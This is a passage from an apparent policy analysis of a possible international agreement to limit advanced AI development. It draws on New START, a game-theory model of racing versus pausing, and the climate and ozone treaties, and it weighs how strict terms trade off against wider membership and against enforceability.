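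In December, four senators from both parties asked the president to put the modernisation money in future budgets and to protect it from any limits on non-defence spending. Obama replied that he would pursue the programme "for as long as I am President" and treat the money on the same basis as defence spending. Lamar Alexander, a Republican who had signed the request, then announced that he would vote for the treaty. In his speech, printed with both letters in the Congressional Record (2010), he said that without modernisation the country might be left with "a collection of wet matches". His other reasons included the inspections of Russian warheads and the military's assurance that the treaty would not interfere with missile defence.

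The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 65 needed. Democrats and their independent allies supplied 58 votes, so the treaty needed at least seven Republicans and got 13. Corker voted for it and Kyl voted against. Nobody can tell from the result how many votes the money changed.

The senators also attached conditions, set out in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. He also had to certify that he would request full funding for two new facilities, one for plutonium in New Mexico and one for uranium in Alexander's home state, Tennessee. He had to tell Russia that the United States would continue to develop missile defences.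 If Congress provided less money than the ten-year plan required, he had to report on whether staying in the treaty still served the national interest.

Congress soon provided less than the president requested. Six days after New START took effect in February 2011, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee proposed a warhead budget $312 million below the request, though Congress later restored some of the money. Reif, writing for a group that campaigns for arms control, blames House Republicans for the shortfall. But in 2012 the administration itself delayed the plutonium facility by at least five years, partly because other projects had become expensive. Some Republicans then accused it of breaking its promise and tried to block money for carrying out the treaty.

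Supporters of nuclear disarmament got lower limits and inspections, and in return accepted higher spending on the remaining weapons. A president who wanted the Senate to approve a cap on AI training might likewise have to promise more money for military AI that the cap did not cover. A non-binding declaration needs no Senate vote, so it would not require such a promise.

### When a pause is in each state's interest

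Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that neither great power would agree to one, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad a loss of control would be.

The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state scores 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. If its rival does so, the state scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states score −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. When technological uncertainty (σ) is low, at 0.1, racing against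 an equally capable rival that pauses raises that chance from 50% to 82%.

Under the formulas, with W at 1, two evenly matched states both race if C is below about 1.6, although both would do better if both paused. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. If C is above 8.9, each does better to pause whatever the other does. Both thresholds are lower when there is more uncertainty or when winning matters less.

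| Two evenly matched states | A joint pause can hold if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A large lead can make a pause harder to agree on. Suppose C is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The frontrunner would pause even if its rival raced. But the laggard would race, because racing against a frontrunner that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Evenly matched states could keep a joint pause at the same value of C. Export controls that widen the American lead might therefore get the United States better terms in Nash's model but make China less willing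 to pause in this one.

However, when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, so two evenly matched states each have an even chance of winning. Neither would have that chance under the MIRI draft. The result therefore supports slower, more careful development better than it supports a halt, provided that a pause removes the danger. If a pause removed only part of the danger, it would be worth less.

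The thresholds also depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk, and therefore gained a state less speed, C would have to reach about 2.9 before evenly matched states could keep a joint pause. The model leaves out inspections and a second round. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a pause could serve both states' interests and still fail because neither could verify it. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

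Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly. They cite open letters from researchers, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several countries have founded. This evidence shows that concern grew, but not that any government's C has passed 1.6. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a government can found a safety institute while continuing to race.

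The model also uses the same C for both states, although one government may be more afraid than the other. In Nash's example, if fear of a catastrophe lowers both no-deal outcomes by 10, the deal is worth more to both states and the split stays at 65 and 35. If only the leader is afraid and its no-deal outcome falls from 50 to 40, its share drops to 60. The more worried government gets worse terms, so it has a reason to play down the danger in the talks, even if that danger is why it wants an agreement.

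## Strict terms against wide membership: the climate record

Unlike a deal between two leading AI states, treaties on ozone and the climate have needed well over a hundred signatures, and their negotiators have had to decide how much strictness to give up for more members. Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth and participation. Depth is how much an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done, and participation is how many of the parties that matter have joined. Few treaties have had much of both.

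### Four members out of a hundred

No outside authority can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps to it because it would be worse off if it left or cheated. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) modelled such agreements in two ways, one of which let countries deal with each other indefinitely. In both models, the agreements could achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

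In a simplified version with 100 identical countries, each country can cut its pollution by one unit. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and benefits every country, including that one, by 3. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 10 to get 3. Countries first choose whether to join a treaty, and the members then decide together whether to cut.

| Members that cut | Net gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
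|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 290 | – |

Four members gain 2 each. If one left, cutting emissions would cost each of the other three 10 and bring each a benefit of 9. They would stop cutting, and the country that left would gain nothing, so all four stay. A fifth country would gain 5 as a member, but it gains 12 by staying out while the four carry on. The treaty therefore stays at four members, who gain 8 between them, while the 96 outsiders gain 1,152. The combined gain is 4% of what full cooperation would bring.

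Economists call a treaty internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this theory to infectious diseases and describes a carrot and a stick that keep members in. The carrot is that members do more when a country joins, and the stick is that they do less when one leaves, which hurts both the country that left and themselves. In the paper's example, the stick works only while the treaty has exactly four members. With five, one could leave and the others would still cooperate.

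Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on a 2016 paper by Barrett give the general rule for this kind of model. Members act only if their number exceeds the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. Here that ratio is 10 divided by 3, or about 3.3, so the treaty needs four members, and it never gets more.

Unfortunately, this rule means that more countries join when there is less to gain from cooperating. If the benefit of each cut doubles to 6, the stable treaty shrinks from four members to two, because two countries are now enough to make cutting worthwhile. If the benefit falls to 0.101, all 100 countries join, but each gains only 0.1. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while on others even 200 are few enough.

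Other versions of the theory also predict small treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a proof that if costs and benefits follow the quadratic formulas economists often use, a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are. Large treaties become possible when countries differ, but according to one study the paper cites, only if the treaties include countries that contribute little.

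Negotiators could try to avoid the problem with an entry rule, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, notes that almost all environmental treaties have had one, and considers such rules a promising explanation for treaties that do better than the theory predicts. If the treaty in the example required all 100 countries, each would have to choose between gaining 290 and gaining nothing. But if one country refused, the other 99 could still gain 287 each by going ahead, so the country that refused might reasonably expect them to drop the rule.

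### When weaker terms cut more pollution

The standard theory assumes that members do whatever is best for them as a group, which means large cuts. Finus asked what happens if they aim for smaller cuts. Smaller cuts do not always attract more members. If countries in the example above cut by half a unit, at a cost of 5 and a benefit of 1.5, the treaty still has four members and achieves half as much.

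Weaker terms can help when each further cut costs more than the one before, as it usually does with pollution. An ambitious treaty makes its members pay for the most expensive cuts, so they save a lot by leaving. In one of Finus's two numerical examples, each country's benefit rises with the logarithm of its own emissions, and every unit emitted anywhere does the same damage to every country. Suppose there are 100 such countries, and each emits one unit without a treaty.

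| Share of the damage to the group that members take into account | Stable membership | Cut by each member | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| Half | 5 | 60% | 3% |
| A tenth | 27 | 63% | 17% |

The weakest rule in the table achieves 17 times as much as the strongest. Each of its members even cuts emissions slightly more than each member of the ambitious treaty, because every cut benefits more members. Its terms are weak only compared with what would be best for the 27 members as a group, which is for each to cut its emissions by 96%. Under those terms, nearly all of them would do better to leave.

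Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, concluded that modest targets can bring in more countries and produce more successful treaties, although they cannot reach the best possible outcome. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, considered treaties that every country joins, with the strictest terms compatible with full membership. He concluded that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a narrow but deep one.

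Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explained that countries are less tempted to break a modest obligation, so a smaller and more believable punishment is enough to hold them to it. Wide membership suits climate change especially well, because spreading a given cut in emissions over more countries lets each avoid its most expensive measures. But the countries still free-ride, since they all join but do too little, so the number of signatures on a treaty is a poor measure of its success.

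VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says that climate negotiators have confirmed Barrett's 1994 prediction "with depressing regularity". The three best-known agreements fit his theory less closely than this suggests.

### Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The European Union was to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. Developing countries had no targets.

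In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave other countries more bargaining power. The protocol would take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%. The countries other than the United States had produced 64%, so Russia could block the protocol by itself, as could Japan and Canada if they acted together.

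Japan, Canada and Russia all won concessions on forests, which absorb carbon as they grow. In July 2001, governments meeting in Bonn let Japan count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year from managed forests towards its target, and Canada up to 12 million. Japan's allowance came to nearly 4% of its 1990 emissions, so it could meet most of its 6% cut without burning less fuel. Russia received about 17.6 million tonnes, asked for more, and got 33 million at Marrakesh that November. It hardly needed the forests to meet its target, since its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, but it could sell any allowance it did not use.

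By June 2003, 110 parties had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but they accounted for only 43.9% of the relevant emissions, as Crossen (2003) recorded in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The remaining members had accepted weaker terms in exchange for wider participation, and still did not have the largest emitter.

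Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions were well above its target, and the environment minister said that complying would mean sending about C$14 billion abroad to buy emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could hold Canada to account for missing the target. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new targets for the period after 2012.

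Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, blamed the negotiators for settling the targets first and only later worrying about whether countries would join and comply. In 1999 he had warned that the Kyoto Protocol might never take effect, or might fall apart after it did. It did take effect, but only after the concessions on forests, and his warning that it might then fall apart proved partly right.

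The theory does not fully explain Kyoto. The European Union accepted one of the largest cuts and kept to it, although a model of identical, self-interested countries would predict that it would leave the cuts to others. Stricter targets might not have been better either. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considered Kyoto's limits too generous but thought that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also made countries join and comply.

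### Montreal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main counterexample to the theory because it came to combine strict terms with wide membership. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with two dozen countries. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, which dates the end of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide.

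The first terms were fairly modest. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. In 1990, the members replaced the halving with a complete phase-out and set up a fund through which rich countries would pay poor ones to comply. Two years later they brought the phase-out date forward.

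The original protocol also barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Such a ban changes the decision to join. In the example with 100 countries, a country that joins an existing treaty loses 7, because its own cut costs 10 and brings it a benefit of 3. Suppose the ban costs an outsider 0.5 for each member. Once a treaty has 15 members, an outsider loses 7.5 by staying out, so every remaining country prefers to join. Below that number, countries still prefer to stay out.

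A trade ban also hurts the members that impose it. If each member loses 0.5 for every outsider it stops trading with, the tipping point rises from 15 members to 57. A ban therefore works best when the treaty's first members already make up most of the market. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) reports that the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82% of the world's CFCs.

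Outsiders also had to believe that the members would carry out the threat to stop trade. Barrett thinks they did, mainly because members had a reason to stop trade even at some cost, as they worried that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and undermine their own efforts. He adds that the payments made the threat fair, since some poor countries had little interest in protecting the ozone layer and without them would have been paying for a benefit that mostly went to others.

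Barrett doubts that payments alone do much, however. Instead of making rich countries cut their own emissions, a treaty has to make them pay for cuts elsewhere, and they can free-ride on that too. Finus notes that members of the ozone and biodiversity treaties owed large sums in unpaid contributions by 2004.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and they found substitutes. The US government estimated that the health benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the cost of the cuts, so the United States had reason to act even if few others did. In the example, a country in this position would get back more than 10 from its own cut, so it would not need a treaty to make the cut worthwhile.

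*Earth stewardship* describes a similar arrangement for the climate, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, in which participating countries would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get. But making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and Barrett considers it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded product. He also fears that broad sanctions would damage the trading system. In 2008 he instead proposed splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

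### Paris

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries gave up negotiating targets jointly. Each country chooses its own pledge and updates it every five years. The agreement obliges countries to submit pledges and report on them, but not to achieve them.

The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with emission targets covering their whole economies, and that word almost stopped the United States from joining. American lawyers objected that it would create a new legal duty, which might require the Senate's approval. On the last evening, the other governments agreed to replace "shall" with "should", and the secretariat presented the change as the correction of a mistake. President Obama could then join without a Senate vote.

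Nearly every country joined, but the concession did not keep the United States in. President Trump withdrew in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Avoiding a Senate vote had made the agreement easier to join, but it also let a later president leave just as easily. No other country followed the United States out the first time, which counts against the fear that a treaty must collapse when one large country leaves, although countries that set their own targets had little to gain by leaving.

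In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carried out all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under current policies. The Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C, and for 1.5°C if possible. A year earlier, the programme's estimate for full pledges was 2.6–2.8°C, but about 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method. The programme expected the second American withdrawal from the agreement to add about 0.1°C.

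These figures show that a treaty can have almost universal membership and still fall well short of its own goal. They do not measure the agreement's depth, because that would require knowing what governments would have done without it. Some of the improvement surely comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries.

### Different terms for different members

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on all members having to do the same thing, which many treaties do not require. Suppose 11 states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, decide by majority vote on a single limit for all members. If all 11 join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the five that want the least pollution join, the third state's preferred limit wins, and it is stricter. Letting in reluctant states therefore weakens the terms for everybody.

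If each state can have its own limit, a reluctant state can get an easier one without weakening anyone else's. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a limit for each, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
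|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other greener states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The broader treaty also brings deeper cuts, because the fifth state's cut, though only one-third, is enough to persuade three of the others to cut by 89% instead of 67%.

The model's weak point is its requirement that every state accept the treaty. The fifth state would rather stay out while the others cut emissions. In the model's units, it loses 0.55 as an outsider, 0.74 as a member and 4 if there is no treaty. It joins only because its refusal would leave everyone without one. Real treaties rarely need every relevant state to join, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. His argument shows that separate terms can keep reluctant members from weakening the others' commitments, but such terms don't remove the temptation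 to free-ride, which keeps Barrett's treaties small.

Members of the Kyoto Protocol had separate targets, so Australia's lenient limit did not loosen Europe's. But the protocol could take effect without the United States, so the Americans could stay out and still benefit from other countries' cuts. Treating countries differently can also drive some away, as happened when the lack of limits for developing countries turned the US Senate against the protocol. It also gives each government something to haggle over. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's laboratory experiment, groups cooperated most when they negotiated a single minimum for all.

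### Counting ratifications

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any country could ratify. They noted whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or monitoring provisions. They counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006 and estimated each feature's effect on ratification, allowing for the treaty's age, subject and other features.

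| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Targets deterred countries from joining, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members. Money and technical help seemed to matter far more.

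There are two reasons to be cautious about the optimistic part. Bernauer and colleagues concede that most enforcement provisions in environmental treaties may be too weak to worry governments. They also could not study treaties that governments never concluded. If negotiators drop strict rules whenever those rules would drive countries away, the strict rules that survive will look harmless. The researchers therefore think they probably underestimate how much specific targets, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter countries from joining.

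The very large estimate for assistance has a similar problem. Negotiators are most likely to offer help to developing countries when they need those countries to join, so the push for wide membership may partly explain the assistance. The estimate is therefore weak grounds for expecting a fund to multiply a treaty's membership by seven.

The main result also depends on the details of the analysis. In a 2010 version of the study, Bernauer and colleagues found that specific targets had no statistically significant effect. The data may also be incomplete. They counted 109 ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol by 2006, but Crossen had already reported 110 in 2003.

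Two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi (2016), later got a less encouraging result in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*. They tracked ratification year by year across about 160 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: specific targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. A hard treaty lowered the odds of ratification in a given year by almost 24%. Countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority in the legislature were also slower to ratify.

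The two studies agree that assistance is associated with wider membership and that precise, demanding texts put some countries off, though the second effect is modest. Neither study measures depth directly, because a numerical target can be generous, as Russia's Kyoto target was specific but required nothing of it. Both also count every country once, so ratification by a small island state adds as much to the total as ratification by the United States. Bernauer and colleagues checked rich and populous countries separately and found similar patterns, but a treaty can lose one decisive member without any visible change in the averages.

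### Two states and a third

A single decisive member matters more in AI than in climate, because a few states hold most of the computing power and the United States and China hold most of that. Suppose only those two can build the most dangerous models. A state that holds back loses 10 units, perhaps in growth and military strength, and the reduced danger is worth 6 units to each of the two.

| States that hold back | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each state that does not |
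|---|---|---|
| One of two | −4 | 6 |
| Both of two | 2 | – |
| Two of three | 2 | 12 |
| All three | 8 | – |

Neither the United States nor China would hold back alone, since it would give up 10 to gain 6. If both hold back, each comes out 2 ahead. If China then left, the United States would be giving up 10 to gain 6 and would stop too, so China would end up with nothing instead of 2. The same would happen to the United States if it left, so neither can free-ride.

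The cost and benefit are the same as in the 100-country example with a benefit of 6, where the stable treaty also had two members but left 98 countries outside. With only two states in total, a two-member treaty includes everyone and achieves all that cooperation can. The states also do not need an artificial entry rule, because each can be sure that if it left, the other would stop cooperating.

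This is a good reason not to apply the pessimism of the climate models directly to AI. It also weakens the case for modest terms. Kyoto's negotiators accepted shallower cuts to bring enough emissions under the treaty. A US–China agreement that loosened its limits to attract dozens of countries without large data centres would gain very little, at least at first.

An indispensable member can demand concessions, however. Russia got its forest allowance doubled once Kyoto could not take effect without its membership, and either AI power could hold out for better terms in the same way. The agreement also requires both governments to take the danger seriously, which no choice of members can ensure. If one of them values each state's restraint at 4 instead of 6, it would give up 10 to gain 8, so it would refuse.

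When a third capable state is added and the first two hold back, the newcomer gets 12 by carrying on and only 8 by joining them, so it stays out. Each original member would also rather be the outsider, because it would get 12 instead of 2 if the newcomer took its place. Barrett calls the difference between two players and three "huge". When countries can renegotiate a treaty, two of them can sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future, but three or more may not be able to.

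The table also understates how much the newcomer can harm the others. A country that stays out of a climate treaty adds its own emissions but does not undo anyone else's cuts. A third state that keeps building more dangerous AI could make the other two states' restraint almost worthless. If its progress lowers the benefit of each state's restraint from 6 to below 5, the two members lose more from restraint than they gain, and the agreement ends even though neither has cheated.

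More states are likely to become able to train advanced models if training keeps getting cheaper. At the rate of improvement that the MIRI drafters cite, training a model that only two states can afford today would take one-ninth as much computation in two years. If those two states had an agreement, they would then have to either bring in the newcomers or stop them from catching up.

The Montreal Protocol is a somewhat useful precedent here, because advanced AI chips resemble CFCs more than greenhouse gases. A few companies make them, and customs officers can in principle identify them. Members that refused to sell chips to outsiders would lose some sales, but they would have a reason to carry out the threat, because doing so would slow down the countries most likely to undermine the agreement. A ban on everything that companies produce with the help of AI would face the same difficulty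 as a tax on the carbon in every traded product.

The comparison works only while the members control the supply. The Montreal Protocol's first members used 82% of the world's CFCs, and an outsider had few other trading partners. The United States and China could put outsiders in a similar position if their agreement included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which make the most advanced chips or the equipment and memory they need. Those four have little prospect of leading a race to superintelligence, but if the agreement left them out, a third state could buy what it needed to enter the race from them.

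## Strict terms against enforceable terms

Countries can undermine an AI agreement by staying out and carrying on as before, or by joining and cheating. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time, but adds that nobody has supplied the evidence. If Henkin was right, negotiators might be able to write strict rules for AI and worry little about enforcing them, though that depends on why compliance is high.

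### Haydn instead of Mahler

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that high compliance may show only that states sign treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and 15 in a district that has cut nothing. Both districts' orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to easier music such as Haydn, so she can learn little from the number of mistakes without allowing for the difficulty of the pieces.

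A treaty's depth is how much it requires governments to change what they would otherwise have done. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement of 1979, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had already planned. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence that governments would keep strict ones. Compliance with the Paris declaration on AI would be weak evidence too, because its promise on outside evaluation is so hedged that developers can keep it without changing much.

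### Why deeper cuts need longer punishment

Downs and colleagues then modelled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on imports and could agree to cut it. As in Fearon's model, the countries face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but after a breach both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods, not necessarily permanently.

As tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country starts from the tariff that suits it best, so a small cut does it almost no harm, but each further cut harms it more than the last. Suppose a country gains 10 from each step the other country cuts, and loses a total of 1 if it cuts its own tariff by one step, 4 for two steps and 9 for three. A one-step treaty is then worth 9 to each country, and a country that cheats by not cutting gains 1 more. A three-step treaty is worth 21, and a country that cheats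 gains 9 more. Going from one step to three slightly more than doubles the benefit of the treaty but makes the gain from cheating nine times as large.

Punishment deters cheating if the cheat loses at least as much as it gained. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a benefit in the next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now. A cheat that loses the treaty for the next two periods therefore loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, times what the treaty is worth in one period. If it loses the treaty forever, the loss is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, times that one-period value.

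| Length of punishment | Cost to the cheat, in periods of treaty benefit (discount factor 0.95) | Same, with a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| 3 periods | 2.71 | 1.95 |
| 10 periods | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Endless | 19 | 4 |

In the tariff model, deterring cheating on a 5% tariff cut requires two periods of punishment. A country that cheats for one period before punishment starts must therefore gain between 0.95 and 1.85 times the treaty's value to it per period. At a cut of 37.19%, the gain is 19 times that per-period value, which is the most that even a permanent return to high tariffs can take away. The threat of punishment cannot sustain a deeper cut, although both countries might want one.

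The 37.19% depends on the costs and benefits that Downs and colleagues chose, so it doesn't measure how far any real treaty can go. Governments can also use penalties from outside the treaty. Whether a penalty works depends on how much it hurts the cheat, so a government that retaliates in equal measure may still do too little.

### Fifty environmental agreements

Real treaties show a similar pattern. Downs (1998) reported in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* on 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement; the correlation between the two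 scores was 0.74, out of a maximum of 1.

Downs calls the depth score "admittedly crude". It measures how much members' behaviour changed after an agreement was signed, so it includes changes that cheaper technology would have caused anyway. Governments that care a lot about a problem may also cut more and accept tougher penalties, without the penalties causing the cuts. A better test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but governments rarely sign deep agreements without enforcement.

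Strong enforcement did not seem to keep these agreements small. Seven of the 50 started with much stronger enforcement and added members over time, growing by an average of 308%. Another 14 started with broad membership and soft obligations. They typically changed behaviour less, and nearly a third appeared to have achieved nothing. Seven agreements is a small sample, but the result fits the larger study by Bernauer and colleagues, in which enforcement provisions did not noticeably reduce ratification.

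### When a breach is not cheating

Researchers of the "managerial" school think enforcement matters much less. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, assume that states usually mean to comply. Officials follow established rules out of habit, and a government has little reason to sign a treaty that conflicts with its interests. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this, but they find it more useful than the opposite assumption.

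They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Rich countries can fall short too. Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear weapons programme from American and West German suppliers, although both governments restricted such exports.

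If a member cannot comply, punishing it achieves little. The managerial school prefers to clarify the rule, provide money and expertise, and make members' conduct more visible. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also warn, in a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues, that punishing a minor breach may set off "a long echo of alternating retaliations" and deprive a government of support it will need later. They compare treaties to speed limits. American police tolerate drivers who go somewhat over the limit, and the system still works because few go far over it.

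Downs answers that unclear wording and incapacity can be deliberate. Negotiators may leave a phrase vague because they could not agree, and a government can underfund its regulator. If the usual response to a breach is financial help, other members may also learn that complying is not urgent.

### Tankers, trade and missiles

The managerial school often cites oil tankers as an example. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Almost every owner installed them, even though they were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school stresses that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate,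 which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners probably complied because violations were easy to detect and detention was expensive.

Trade agreements fit the enforcement argument better. Under GATT, the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed fish, though all three were rich countries that understood the rules and could follow them. When governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

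Downs suggests that governments kept GATT's penalties weak on purpose. Leaders wanted free trade most of the time but also wanted to be able to protect an industry in a bad recession. A government unsure how it will view AI in five years has a similar reason to resist strong penalties, even if it fully supports the limits today.

Nuclear treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range warheads by about 40%. Neither had provisions to punish violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is more convincing for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Governments can evidently agree on deep cuts without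 formal penalties when they value what they are giving up less than they once did.

### Violations that governments overlook

Penalties do not deter violations if governments will not use them. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that democracies repeatedly overlook violations to protect the arms-control process, because leaders who have promoted a treaty do not want to tell voters that it has failed and that they are less safe. In the 1930s, Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was almost 50% heavier than announced. Britain's director of naval construction suggested that German designers might simply not have to be "meticulously accurate".

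Dodge finds the same reluctance in later cases. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019, and Russia expanded the prohibited activity in the meantime. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, two of the treaty's American negotiators wrote that this did not jeopardise supreme US interests. Dodge wants Congress to make each administration state in advance how it would respond to violations, and thinks the United States would probably be safer without arms control as it now practises it.

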